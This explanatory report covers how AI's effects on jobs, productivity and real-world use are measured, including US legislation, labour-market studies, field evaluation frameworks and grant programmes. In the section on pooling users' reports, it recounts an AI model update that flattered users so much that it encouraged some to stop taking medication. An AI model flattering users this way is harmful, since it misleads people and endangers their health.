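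The Trump administration's AI Action Plan calls on the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis to study AI's effects on the labour market. The plan would coordinate this work through an AI Workforce Research Hub, which two proposals in Congress also support. One, the *AI Workforce PREPARE Act* (2025), includes a search for ways to make the Labor Department's occupational forecasts more accurate and to estimate the value of each new data collection. Estimating that value is sensible because a question that sounds useful may produce answers nobody can interpret. In March 2026 a bipartisan group of senators urged the agencies to ask businesses how many hires, job postings and layoffs resulted directly from their use of AI. Goldschlag supports trying such questions in the monthly survey of job openings but expects them to work for only a few years.

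### Voluntary or compulsory reporting

Surveys and payroll records still contain little about what people do with AI. Developers have this information, and the *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026* would give them a way to share it with the government. Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Ted Budd, a Republican, introduced the bill on 30 April 2026.

Under the bill, AI providers and their large business customers could send the Labor Department aggregated figures on the tasks people use AI for, where those people are, their age ranges, and how usage changes over time. The data would have to be at least 91 days old, and a company's first submission would cover the previous two years. The department would publish the combined figures in a public database without attributing any to a company. It would also issue standard formats and task categories. These could reduce the differences in how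 Google, Anthropic and OpenAI classify the same conversation, although the guidance on formats would not be binding.

Nobody would have to take part, and federal agencies could not draw adverse conclusions about a company that declined. The government could go to court only over deliberate misrepresentation.

Despite its title, the bill doesn't include hiring, layoffs or wages in its list of data. The bill would produce statistics on use, and a separate working group would look for better ways to combine public data on workers' ages and occupations. The bill also excludes anything that a company's contracts forbid it to share. Contracts with business customers often restrict what a provider may do with the customers' data, so the business use missing from ATLAS could well be missing from these statistics too.

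Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI support the bill, according to the announcement from Sen. Mark Warner's office, *Warner, Budd Introduce Legislation to Collect Data on AI's Impact* (2026). Chan Park, OpenAI's head of policy for the United States and Canada, said the bill would help show "how AI is actually being used across the economy", so that policy could be based on evidence rather than speculation. Some of these companies already publish such figures, so the bill would mainly add common categories, two years of history, and a publisher that doesn't sell AI.

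The argument for voluntary reporting is that companies are more likely to cooperate when they don't fear exposing customers or trade secrets. The bill's sponsors also hope that a single federal system will prevent rules that vary from state to state. A voluntary system could probably also start sooner, because Congress wouldn't have to decide which companies must report and what happens if they don't.

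The main objection is that companies could decline to join, or leave when the figures became embarrassing. Either would also affect the combined statistics. Suppose one developer reports 100 million conversations, 40% of them about programming, and another reports 300 million, 10% of them about programming. The published share is 17.5%. If the second developer drops out, the published share rises to 40% although nobody has changed how they use AI, and readers of the database might be unable to tell why.

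Warner had already proposed a bill in November 2025 that would make reporting compulsory. According to the National Law Review's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025), it would initially require publicly traded companies and federal agencies to report layoffs due to AI, along with related hiring, retraining and positions left unfilled. Compulsory reporting would make the data far more complete, because companies with bad news couldn't opt out.

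But a legal duty to report layoffs due to AI doesn't help a company work out which layoffs AI caused. Companies may also name AI to impress investors, or avoid naming it to reassure staff. Their attributions are unstable. According to Lichtenberg, in May 2026 the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 38,579 announced job cuts that employers blamed on AI, and in October it counted 1,265. AI's effect on employment is unlikely to have shrunk by 97% in five months, though a few large announcements can dominate a month's count.

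It would make more sense to compel companies to report facts they know, such as how much they spend on AI and how many people they employ in each occupation. Statisticians could then estimate AI's effect by comparing firms. Goldschlag proposes something similar using data from AI developers. Statistical agencies could match the developers' lists of business customers to confidential employment records. The Workforce Transparency Act would not provide for such matching, because it accepts only data that don't identify an employer.

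## Economists' questions about growth, jobs and productivity

Managers often can't tell how AI has changed their firm's output or payroll, so economists try to estimate these effects from data. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) lists nine "grand challenges" for economists, from economic growth to the meaning of life in a world with little work.

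### The nine grand challenges

The agenda counts AI as transformative if total factor productivity grows at least three to five times as fast as its historical average, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), a technology writer who summarised it. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) explains that labour productivity is output per hour worked, while total factor productivity also counts capital as an input. If a warehouse buys robots and ships twice as many parcels with the same staff, its labour productivity doubles, but its total factor productivity rises by less because the robots are an input too.

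If productivity has historically grown by about 1% a year, transformative AI would raise that to 3% to 5%. After ten years, productivity would be 22% to 47% higher than if it had kept growing at 1%. By this definition, an AI system that proved every open conjecture in mathematics would not be transformative if productivity in hospitals, construction and shops kept growing at its usual rate.

This assumption determines which questions seem worth asking. Economists studying an ordinary technology ask which occupations will shrink and where the workers will go, while those studying transformative AI ask whether wages will still support most households, and what governments could tax if they don't. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek held a conference at Stanford in September 2025 and asked the contributors to "suspend disbelief" and assume that such AI exists. Their *Introduction for "The Economics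 of Transformative AI"* summarises the results. In Pascual Restrepo's model, wages converge to the cost of the computing power that could replace the worker, and labour's share of income approaches zero. Ben Jones finds that experiments, regulatory approval and slow human adoption would hold back innovation even if intelligence were unlimited. Today's data can't refute either result, because both are about an economy that doesn't exist yet.

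The table gives a judgement on each challenge, based on what researchers can do with the AI that exists now.

| Grand challenge | Today | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Economic growth | Measured | Statistics cover output and productivity, though isolating AI's share takes a model |
| Invention and innovation | Measured | Laboratories can time research with AI and without it |
| Income distribution | Measured | Payroll and tax records show jobs, wages and profits |
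| Decision-making power | Measured for markets, neither for politics | Firms have market shares, but political influence has no agreed unit |
| Geoeconomics | Modelled only | Nobody can run a trial of deterrence between states |
| Information flows | Measured | Experiments can test whether AI spreads true or false beliefs |
| Safety and alignment | Modelled only | A central question weighs growth against human extinction |
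| Meaning and well-being | Neither | What people should live for is a question of values |
| Transition | Modelled only | Sudden mass unemployment caused by AI has no precedent |

Surveys have recorded people's happiness for decades, but nobody knows whether people in a society without work would be more like retirees, who often become happier, or people who lose their jobs, who become less happy. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2024) note this contrast in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, an earlier draft of the agenda.

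The 2024 draft also proposed a public dashboard to show whether explosive growth is approaching. It would track, among other things, computing power, energy use, wages, interest rates and the share of national income that goes to workers. In 2021, the economist William Nordhaus had looked for signs that computers were replacing labour fast enough to cause such growth, and mostly found none. A dashboard could show whether the economy is moving towards the conditions Restrepo's model assumes, though it couldn't test the model itself.

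### Multiplying tasks by savings

The best-known estimate of how much AI will raise productivity assumes nothing transformative. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT, made it in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), using this approximation:

gain in total factor productivity ≈ share of tasks affected × average cost saving.

The share weights each task by its value in the economy. If AI affects tasks worth 10% of the economy and makes them 20% cheaper, the economy gains about 2%.

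Acemoglu took the exposure ratings of Eloundou and colleagues and calculated that AI could affect 19.9% of tasks. From a study of computer vision, he took the estimate that firms would find it profitable to automate 23% of exposed tasks within ten years. For savings, he averaged two early experiments, one on professional writing and one on customer support, and got 27% of labour costs. Labour makes up only about 53.5% of the cost of these tasks, so the saving on total cost is smaller. The calculation is

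0.199 × 0.23 ≈ 0.046 (tasks affected)

0.27 × 0.535 ≈ 0.144 (cost saving)

0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066,

or 0.66% over ten years, less than 0.07% a year. Acemoglu then lowered this to 0.53%, on the grounds that the experiments had tested tasks that are unusually easy for AI to learn.

Because the inputs are multiplied together, moderate changes to each of them produce a large change in the result. The first row of the table has Acemoglu's inputs, and the other rows have invented ones.

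| Tasks exposed | Share of these automated | Labour cost saved | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19.9% | 23% | 27% | 0.66% |
| 19.9% | 60% | 27% | 1.7% |
| 19.9% | 60% | 50% | 3.2% |
| 50% | 60% | 50% | 8.0% |

Each input in the last row is at most about 2.6 times Acemoglu's, but the resulting gain is 12 times as large. That gain, 8%, is still far below the 22% that the agenda's definition requires. AI would have to cut labour costs by 70% in 60% of all tasks to reach 22%.

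The evidence since 2024 suggests that Acemoglu's adoption figure was too low. The American workers surveyed in May 2026 used generative AI for 6.3% of all working hours, already more than the 4.6% of tasks he allowed for by 2034. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because he counted only tasks that would be profitable to automate, and people can use AI without saving anything. Still, adoption seems unlikely to stop here.

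His figure for savings has held up better. In Imas's review of trials, nearly 5,000 developers at three companies completed 26% more code changes with AI, equivalent to spending 21% less time on each. Google measured the same 21% saving in its own offices. Some trials on single tasks found savings above 50%, but METR found that AI slowed experienced programmers down. Most of these trials predate agents that can work alone for hours, so they are weak evidence of how much time AI could save now. The exposure figure is the weakest input because the 2023 rubric behind it gives very different results depending on which model applies it.

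Acemoglu's formula also counts only savings on tasks that people already do. If AI makes research cheaper, the formula counts that saving once, as it would for filing invoices. But faster research can raise productivity in every industry that uses the discoveries, year after year. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2025) therefore also model AI as "an innovation in the method of innovation", with a research sector that supplies ideas to the rest of the economy. Much of the disagreement between modest and enormous forecasts is about whether AI makes existing work cheaper or makes discovery faster. The formula is also an approximation for small changes, so it becomes unreliable in scenarios where AI transforms the economy.

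### Comparing exposed and less exposed workers

Economists usually estimate AI's effect on employment by comparing highly exposed occupations with less exposed ones, before and after AI spread. Suppose employment of young people falls from 100,000 to 94,000 in the exposed occupations and rises from 100,000 to 108,000 in the less exposed ones. If the exposed group had kept pace, it would also number 108,000, so it is 13% below that level (94/108 ≈ 0.87).

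Attributing this gap to AI assumes that both groups would have grown at the same rate without it. That assumption fails if something else hit the exposed occupations at the same time. Higher interest rates, for example, hurt software companies, which employ many exposed workers. The comparison also assumes that AI did not affect employment in the less exposed group. If 1,000 young programmers become care assistants because they can't find programming work, the exposed group loses 1,000 jobs and the less exposed group gains 1,000. The gap widens by 2,000 jobs, although total employment hasn't changed.

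The most prominent study of this kind is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025). It uses monthly records of millions of workers at tens of thousands of firms from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. In the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 6% between late 2022 and September 2025, while employment of older workers rose by 6% to 9%. The researchers also compared more and less exposed workers within the same firm in the same month, so that a bad year for the whole firm couldn't explain the result. Employment of young workers in exposed occupations still fell by 16% relative to employment in less exposed ones.

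The August 2026 revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) extends the data to June and finds that employment of young workers in exposed occupations is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their less exposed peers. By the same measure, the gap was 15% a year earlier. The 16% figure comes from a comparison within firms, so it isn't an earlier point in this series. Firms mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing more, and base pay hardly changed. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, while employment was flat or rising where AI mostly complements workers. There was no sign of widespread job losses across the economy.

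The researchers tested several other explanations for the gap. It remains when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations, or control for remote work and exposure to higher interest rates. It also kept widening well after interest rates had peaked. A pandemic hiring boom doesn't fully explain it, because by November 2022 young workers in AI-exposed jobs had already returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position relative to others.

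But the revision also weakened the case in some ways. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) reports that the gap shrinks after accounting for education, that some of the divergence began before generative AI was widely used, and that the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. After the researchers improved their data processing, the estimates that account for each firm's overall hiring also became more sensitive to the choice of statistical model. This is the most serious problem, because the comparison within firms was the best reason to think that the 2025 result didn't just reflect struggling companies. The researchers call their findings descriptive and say they can't yet tell how much AI contributed. The Danish records raise the same doubt, since firms that had adopted AI didn't drive the fall there.

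Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found little effect. They used the monthly Current Population Survey of American households to study graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August 2026. Unemployment in this group is normally almost two percentage points higher in those months, when new graduates look for their first job, so Fairlie and Wu compared the summer of 2026 with the four previous summers. They also compared recent graduates with older graduates and with young people without degrees. Unemployment among recent graduates didn't jump, and it didn't rise significantly relative to either group.

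The official unemployment rate leaves out people who want a job but haven't looked for one in the past four weeks. Fairlie and Wu included them, which raised the rate by nearly two points, but still found no significant increase in 2026. They also found some evidence that unemployment had risen more in occupations where people can work remotely, which suggests a cause other than AI.

The two studies can both be right. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a café doesn't raise the unemployment rate, though she is missing from the payroll of an exposed occupation. Fairlie and Wu also studied graduates of all kinds, many of whom never planned to enter an exposed occupation. If AI had already reduced hiring in 2024 and 2025, those summers would be a poor baseline, and 2026 would look normal by comparison. The household survey is small, so the lack of a significant increase doesn't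 rule out a modest one.

A November 2026 report from the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, also focuses on reduced hiring. It found that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict, according to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the gap to employers hiring fewer people, not to layoffs, and names AI as a possible cause.

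The fall of 700,000 is a count, but the estimate of 1.5 million missing jobs depends on the assumed trend. In a white-collar workforce of 50 million, for example, assuming growth 0.2 percentage points a year slower since early 2020 removes almost 700,000 of the missing jobs. The timing also counts against AI as the main cause. ChatGPT was five months old in April 2023, and few firms could have reorganised around it by then. Interest rates had been rising for a year, and many companies had hired heavily during the pandemic. AI may well have prolonged a slump that it didn't start, but comparing employment with its trend can't separate AI's effect from the effects of interest rates and earlier hiring.

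Economists at the Federal Reserve reviewed the research on both sides in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a staff paper that doesn't represent its official view. They conclude that the effects on the labour market so far "appear small and somewhat mixed". They see some effect on people early in their careers and in a few narrow occupations, and expect most of the transition to come later. This seems a fair reading, although they completed most of their analysis in June, before the latest payroll results. People in their early twenties are a small part of the workforce, so a serious loss for them may have only a small effect on total employment.

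### Why gains in trials can disappear in national figures

Many trials have found that AI makes people more productive, but its effect is much harder to find in national statistics, partly because a large gain in one occupation can be a small gain for the whole economy. Imas summarises a study of 5,172 customer-support agents in which an AI assistant raised the number of problems they solved per hour by about 14%. If customer support accounted for 2% of an economy's work and every agent got the assistant, national labour productivity would see a one-time gain of about 0.3%, spread over the years of the rollout.

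Trials also tend to favor AI by giving people instructions and a task that suits the tool, whereas only 36% of workers in a survey by the consulting firm BCG felt properly trained to use AI. At work, the steps that AI doesn't speed up limit the gain, as they do in AI research. People may also spend the time they save on something that adds little to output.

One firm's gain can come at another's expense. In seven field experiments, customer-service chatbots raised sales by 16%, but some of the extra buyers might otherwise have bought the same thing from a competitor. If every shop installs a chatbot, most of that gain could disappear, even though the experiments measured it correctly.

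Averages can also hide opposite effects. In a study of 640 small-business owners in Kenya, some got an AI adviser for five months. Their average revenue and profit didn't change significantly, but businesses that were already doing well improved by about 15%, while weaker ones did 8% to 10% worse. Output can rise while its quality falls, too. The number of new books tripled between 2022 and 2025, but their average quality declined. Counting titles would exaggerate the gain, and counting only sales could miss what readers gain from a wider choice.

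Firms that adopt AI may even look less productive at first, because their staff spend time on training and reorganisation that produces nothing to sell. Official statistics mostly don't count this work as investment, although it may make the firm more productive later. Economists call the result a productivity J-curve, since measured productivity dips before it rises. This is a plausible account of earlier technologies, but optimists can cite it whether productivity falls or rises. To test it, researchers would need to measure the spending on reorganisation directly and check whether the firms that spent more did better later.

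Studies of whole firms fall between the trials and the national figures in scale. In a study of more than 12,000 European firms from 2019 to 2024, AI adoption raised labour productivity by an average of 4%, with no sign of job losses in the short run. If adopters produced 40% of Europe's output, this would add 1.6% to productivity across the economy, spread over several years. That gain would be valuable but hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations.

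Economists disagree about whether AI has already raised productivity in the United States. In early 2026, Jason Furman, a former White House economist, analysed data showing that labour productivity had grown by 2.8% in the latest year and was 2.2% above the Congressional Budget Office's pre-pandemic forecast. He had doubted that AI was visible in national data, but after seeing these figures he thought it may be contributing to the growth. Brynjolfsson argued in the *Financial Times* that the productivity take-off had begun, and pointed to a revision that removed about 403,000 jobs from the official count while output stayed strong. But with roughly 158 million people on American payrolls, that revision raises estimated output per worker by only about a quarter of a percent.

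Carollo and colleagues think that AI's effect on productivity is still small and that the recent improvement mostly reflects factors that predate generative AI. The timing supports this view, since Furman's average of 2.2% a year covers late 2019 to late 2025, and ChatGPT didn't exist for the first half of that period. Workers can also produce more per hour because they have more equipment, which RAND, a research institute, calls capital deepening. The boom in data centres could therefore raise labour productivity even if AI hadn't made any office more efficient.

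Comparing industries would be more informative than collecting more years of national data. Many things affect productivity at once, so national data alone won't settle whether AI is behind the improvement. If it is, productivity growth should have increased most in the industries that use AI most, and only after they began to use it.

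## Proposals to evaluate AI where it is used

A hospital manager deciding whether to buy an AI system usually has only the model's benchmark scores as evidence. National productivity figures arrive too late, and even good trials were run in other organisations. Several groups of researchers think benchmark scores are the wrong evidence for this decision and have proposed ways to collect better evidence. Most of their work is still at the proposal stage, and the findings so far come from one small government pilot and a few studies of users' reports.

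### Why a good score may not mean a good result

The argument starts from what the manager wants to know, such as whether a system that drafts discharge letters will get patients home sooner without adding mistakes. A benchmark scores only the model's draft, but before a letter goes out, a doctor has to decide what to ask for, notice any errors and correct them, and these habits differ from ward to ward. The score may be a valid measure of how well the model writes letters in a test, but it lacks construct validity as a measure of what the hospital would gain.

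Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, call this variation in people's behaviour "user entropy" and object that benchmarks treat it as noise. The variation can reverse a ranking of models. Suppose model A makes a mistake in 10% of letters and model B in 15%. A's letters read so smoothly that doctors catch only 20% of the mistakes, while they catch 60% of B's. Then 8% of A's letters go out with a mistake, compared with 6% of B's, so the hospital would do better with B even though B scored worse.

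The argument is much weaker where people play little part. Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026), in *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, accept that tests without users may be enough for behaviour that doesn't depend on human interaction. If software transcribes archived recordings, its error rate on a sample of them is most of what the archivists need to know. A very low score is informative in any setting, since no workflow can make up for a model that can't read the language of a patient's notes. Scores should also predict performance on a job better as agents do more of it alone, provided the test resembles the job, as benchmarks built from real work are designed to do.

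### What studies of AI agents measure

Researchers often leave users out of their evaluations of agents. Jafari Meimandi, Aránguiz-Dias and colleagues (2025), in *The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims*, screened 138 papers and reviewed the 84 that met their criteria, all published between January 2023 and April 2025.

| What the paper measured | Share of papers |
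|---|---|
| Technical performance, such as accuracy or speed | 83% |
| Safety and governance | 53% |
| Human-centred factors, such as trust or workload | 30% |
| Economic effects | 30% |
| Both technical and human-centred factors | 15% |
| Anything over a longer period | 5% |

The last row amounts to about four papers. The 30% for human-centred factors is generous, because papers qualified even if a language model had imitated the users' ratings. The breakdown by type of paper is also inconsistent with the overall figures. The technical share is 96% for academic papers and 87% for industry ones, so the overall share cannot be 83%. The human-centred shares have the same problem, so all the figures are best read as approximate.

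The paper's title also claims more than its evidence supports. A count of what researchers measure can show that productivity claims are poorly supported, but not that they are false. Jafari Meimandi and colleagues describe failed deployments, such as a McDonald's drive-through system that added 260 Chicken McNuggets to an order, but these examples are hand-picked, and there is no count of the deployments that went well.

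As a remedy they propose scoring each system from 0 to 1 on four axes and combining the scores:

U = 0.3T + 0.25H + 0.2R + 0.25C,

where T is technical performance, H human-centred factors, R stability over time and C fit with the setting. The weights are their suggestion for high-stakes uses. Adding the scores has an odd consequence. A system that is perfect on three axes but that nobody trusts enough to use (H = 0) still gets 0.75. Multiplying them would give zero, which is closer to what the buyer would get.

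### FRAME's sandbox and metrics hub

Schwartz and Waters wrote their paper for the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME) at Virginia State University. FRAME aims to collect the missing evidence on a large scale and has two parts, a testing sandbox and a metrics hub.

In one example, a transport organisation wants to know which parts of routing, handling exceptions and notifying customers AI can do alone. The organisation sponsors a trial and helps to write realistic scenarios. FRAME gives these to a panel of remote participants, who may include transport specialists, along with a commercial AI system they can use or ignore. Software logs how many steps they take, whether they override the AI's recommendations, and whether they go back to their old way of working. The participants also describe what happened, including where they got confused or gave up. A script runs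 the same scenarios through the AI with no people involved. Human scorers and a language model classify both sets of sessions. If the scripted runs produce good routes but participants override half of them, the sponsor knows that the problem is in how people and the system work together.

The metrics hub turns the classified sessions into six families of indicators: use and reach, patterns of interaction, performance for different groups, warning signs of harm, value to the organisation, and long-term effects on culture. Indicators might include how often people had to redo the AI's work, or how much extra effort speakers of a dialect needed to get the same result as everyone else. FRAME plans to publish some headline figures and license the details to sponsors. Sponsors can pose questions but, according to Schwartz and Waters, have no control over methods, analysis or publication.

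The sandbox would be more realistic than a benchmark but less realistic than a workplace. A nurse on a remote panel has no patients waiting and no colleague at the next desk to ask. The share of panel members who use a tool in a scenario doesn't show how many nurses use it on the ward. To measure impact, FRAME would also need some participants to do the same tasks without AI. The white paper contains no trial results and leaves the exact formulas for all six families until later.

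### One hiring tool in six stages

Because a trial's usefulness depends on the question it is designed to answer, the *CIRCLE* framework (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2027) divides an evaluation into six stages: contextualise, identify, represent, compare, learn and extend.

The first stage is context specification, which Holmes and colleagues illustrate with an invented rail operator of 1,000 employees. The operator wants AI to rank applicants for safety-critical jobs as operations controllers, and recruiters can ask a chatbot about each applicant. Evaluators read the operator's policies, interview the people involved, and turn their worries into constructs, which are named, observable properties. For example, the fear that staff will stop using their own judgement becomes "over-reliance". The evaluators then describe how the tool might cause it. Recruiters who are short of time might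 look at the top-ranked applicants first and come to trust the order. The resulting "context brief" also lists unknowns, such as how often recruiters overrule the ranking and whether they read the chatbot's summary before the application.

Holmes and colleagues stop there, but the other stages might go as follows. In the second, the evaluators need a measure of over-reliance. How often recruiters overrule the ranking is a poor measure, because a rate of 5% could mean either that the tool is excellent or that nobody is checking it. A better test gives recruiters 100 old applications in random order, says that the AI ranked the applications, and tells recruiters the truth afterwards. If recruiters judge each application on its merits, about 20% of the people they shortlist will come from the first 20 places. If 50% do, the recruiters are following the order.

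In the third stage, recruiters from several regions do the exercise, including some who don't normally use AI, because a sample of enthusiasts would give misleading results. The fourth stage compares their choices with automated runs of the tool on the same applications. In the fifth, the operator's managers discuss the results and may decide to hide the ranking until a recruiter has read the application. The sixth stage monitors whether that change works and keeps working after the supplier updates the tool.

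Because the exercise uses old applications, nobody misses out on a job, but recruiters may also take less care than they would with current ones. Much of CIRCLE is what a careful social scientist would do anyway. It is mainly useful because it makes buyers write down what they want to know before anyone picks a test. Schwartz and colleagues' own example, a classroom chatbot, is also invented, so neither paper shows how the procedure works with a real budget or a reluctant manager.

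### NIST's pilot

NIST has already tried some of this in its programme Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), which Schwartz led before FRAME. ARIA tests applications at three levels. Model testing uses a fixed list of prompts. In red teaming, people try to make the application break its rules. In field testing, people use it for ordinary purposes and then fill in a questionnaire. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot with seven applications from five organisations.

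The tasks were harmless substitutes for serious ones, and NIST (2025) gives three examples. One chatbot had to discuss a television series without giving away the plot, as a stand-in for protecting private or dangerous information. A meal planner had to respect people's dietary restrictions, and a travel guide had to avoid stating falsehoods with confidence. Seven annotators assessed 508 conversations, and NIST combined their judgements with the questionnaire answers into a risk score from 0 to 10, with 10 the highest risk.

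| | Travel guide | TV chatbot | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |

Each column covers a different application and task, so the columns can't be compared with one another. In the first two, the application looks riskier with ordinary users than with fixed prompts, as critics of benchmarks would expect. The meal planner looks much less risky with ordinary users, so fixed prompts can evidently exaggerate a risk as well as miss one. Its test prompts were requests for hamburgers and hot dogs that were vegetarian, then safe for someone with a nut allergy, then "the more raw, the better", and few people would make such requests when planning dinner.

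Part of the difference could come from the scoring, because model testing has no questionnaires. But annotators answered the same five questions at both levels, and 13 of the 15 differences in their answers are in the same direction as the differences in the overall scores. The scores don't have margins of error yet, but NIST is working on them.

Annotators also found it hard to tell whether an application had broken its rules, and could not decide in 111 of 741 judgements. They found a violation in 29% of the judgements they did decide, while in the set that NIST calls calibrated the figure was 18% (49 of 267). These rates depend on how the annotators work. They also include conversations in which people were trying to cause violations, so they are a poor guide to ordinary use.

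ARIA isn't a certification programme, as GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* points out. Since the pilot, NIST has been writing guidance for others. In August 2026 it requested comments on *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a general method for building customised assessments, and in September it published a planning manual for ARIA-style evaluations.

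### Pooling users' reports

Testers can easily miss problems they haven't thought of. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users so much that it encouraged some to stop taking their medication. OpenAI hadn't identified the problem beforehand. It withdrew the update about a week later, after complaints spread online. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that would also catch problems too dull or rare to go viral.

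Dai and colleagues propose that people affected by a particular AI system report what went wrong. An administrator would look for patterns in the pooled reports, and certain patterns would trigger action. Databases of AI incidents, by contrast, mostly collect news stories about any system. The proposal is modelled on the American database of vaccine side effects, which helped show that the raised risk of heart inflammation after Covid-19 vaccination was concentrated in younger men. The researchers know of no such public scheme for AI in mainstream use. But a hospital system has collected clinicians' feedback on a tool that writes up appointments, and the reports revealed types of error that may affect patients' safety.

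Like incident reports, pooled reports give a count and not a rate:

reports = uses × error rate × share of errors reported.

In this invented example, two departments of a hospital use the same tool.

| | Cardiology | Paediatrics |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 40 | 10 |
| Appointments | 20,000 | 2,000 |
| Reports per appointment | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Share of errors that doctors report | 10% | 50% |
| Errors per appointment | 2% | 1% |

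Cardiology has four times as many reports as paediatrics, but paediatrics has two and a half times as many per appointment. After allowing for how readily the doctors report errors, cardiology has twice the error rate. A hospital can count its appointments and check a random sample of notes to estimate how many errors go unreported. Only OpenAI knows how many ChatGPT conversations took place, so an outside administrator can compare only the raw report counts in the first row. OpenAI could run the scheme itself, but it could then withhold the results.

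*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025), an earlier paper from the same group, addresses the problem by assuming a limit on how much groups differ in their willingness to report. Suppose a group makes up 10% of a bank's loan applicants but 25% of those who report unfair treatment by its algorithm. Its members are then three times as likely to report as other applicants. If willingness to report differs by at most a factor of two, the group must experience unfair treatment at least 1.5 times as often as other applicants. If willingness could differ by a factor of four, the reports don't show that the group is treated unfairly more often.

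The method also allows repeated checks as reports come in. An administrator who tests each week's reports separately, with a 5% risk of a false alarm each time, has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm in 20 weeks. A sequential test keeps the total risk at 5%. The method can't account for people who never hear of the scheme, and bad-faith reports could still distort its results.

### Cost, speed and results that expire

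A computer can rerun a benchmark in an afternoon, while a field trial needs participants, ethical safeguards and skilled staff. Schwartz and colleagues accept that their approach is slower and more expensive, and that many organisations couldn't sustain it alone. FRAME proposes recruiting panels that many organisations share. This should lower each organisation's costs, but someone still has to sponsor the trial, so a large bank is more likely to get its questions answered than a village school is.

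In reply to the complaint about slowness, Jafari Meimandi and colleagues argue that a few core measures add little work, and that learning early that users distrust a system saves time later. This is plausible, but they don't estimate how much time it would save.

If every hospital defines success for itself, nobody can compare or combine the results. Supporters propose shared scenarios, definitions and scoring rules, with additions for each sector. But standardizing a scenario makes it less like any particular ward, which was the objection to benchmarks. Shared trials could still show how much the setting matters. If a tool saves between 25% and 35% of doctors' time in ten hospitals, an eleventh can probably expect a similar saving, but if the results range from a 20% loss to a 50% saving, it needs its own trial.

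A six-month trial may also describe a model that its supplier has since replaced. Schwartz and Waters want to repeat trials on a regular schedule, as pollsters do, and to test new systems on "digital twins", simulated users based on how earlier participants behaved. But people's habits change with the model. A doctor who finds fewer mistakes will probably stop looking for them, and a simulation based on last year's doctors could miss that change. Some findings about people should last longer than the model. If recruiters tend to follow any ranked list, they will probably still do so after the next update, although someone will have to measure again how good the ranking is.

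## Open Philanthropy's 2023 calls: do test scores predict real work?

Field trials are slow and their results can go out of date, so most buyers would rather use a benchmark if it could predict how useful an AI system will be at work. In November 2023 Open Philanthropy, an American funder now called Coefficient Giving, offered grants for building one. It also offered a much smaller sum for other ways of finding out what language models were doing in the world.

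### What the two calls asked for

Some experts expected language models to automate most remote jobs within a few years, while others thought them a parlour trick, according to the slides from a webinar for applicants, *Two new RFPs on the real-world impacts of LLMs*. More scores on standard benchmarks such as MATH and MMLU would not have settled this disagreement. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, sceptics and people worried about catastrophe predicted the same results on both benchmarks but still disagreed about how dangerous AI was.

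Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals* for benchmarks criticized the existing tests. Most consisted of self-contained questions, and the few for AI agents mostly used games or simple web searches, so even full marks on all of them would not show whether a model could do an accountant's job.

Open Philanthropy therefore wanted tasks from real professions, so that a high score would imply a useful skill. The hardest tasks had to be consequential, meaning that an expert in a well-paid profession would need at least a few hours to do them. An extreme example was AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman's proposal to tell an AI system to make a million dollars. Scores also had to rise gradually, because on several earlier benchmarks models had jumped from below 10% to above 50% too quickly to give any warning. Open Philanthropy thought that high scores on a good benchmark should make sceptics take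 automation seriously, and that low scores should reassure people who feared a catastrophe soon.

Open Philanthropy closed the benchmark call in July 2024 after funding $25 million in grants. The British and American institutes soon added two of the resulting benchmarks, LAB-Bench for biology research and Cybench for hacking, to their tests of new models before release. Neither benchmark measures the office work discussed in the argument about remote jobs.

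The benchmark call excluded randomised trials, surveys and forecasts. These belonged to the other call, now online as Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, which invited productivity trials, polls with random samples, interviews with people who deploy agents, collections of real cases, and forecasts of what would happen in the world if models reached a given benchmark score. Such forecasts address the dispute directly, because people making them have to state what they think a score implies.

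The call for research on use and impact closed in May 2024 after Open Philanthropy had spent $2 million on it. The funder spent more than twelve times as much on testing capability. About a quarter of the $2 million went to three grants. Carnegie Mellon University received $266,805 and the University of California, Santa Barbara received $133,402, both for databases of the ways people use language models. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, received $115,887 for surveys and interviews. The call also funded a panel of experts to forecast AI's capabilities and economic effects. The databases made sense when AI companies published almost nothing about usage, but Google's ATLAS now covers more than 14 million interactions.

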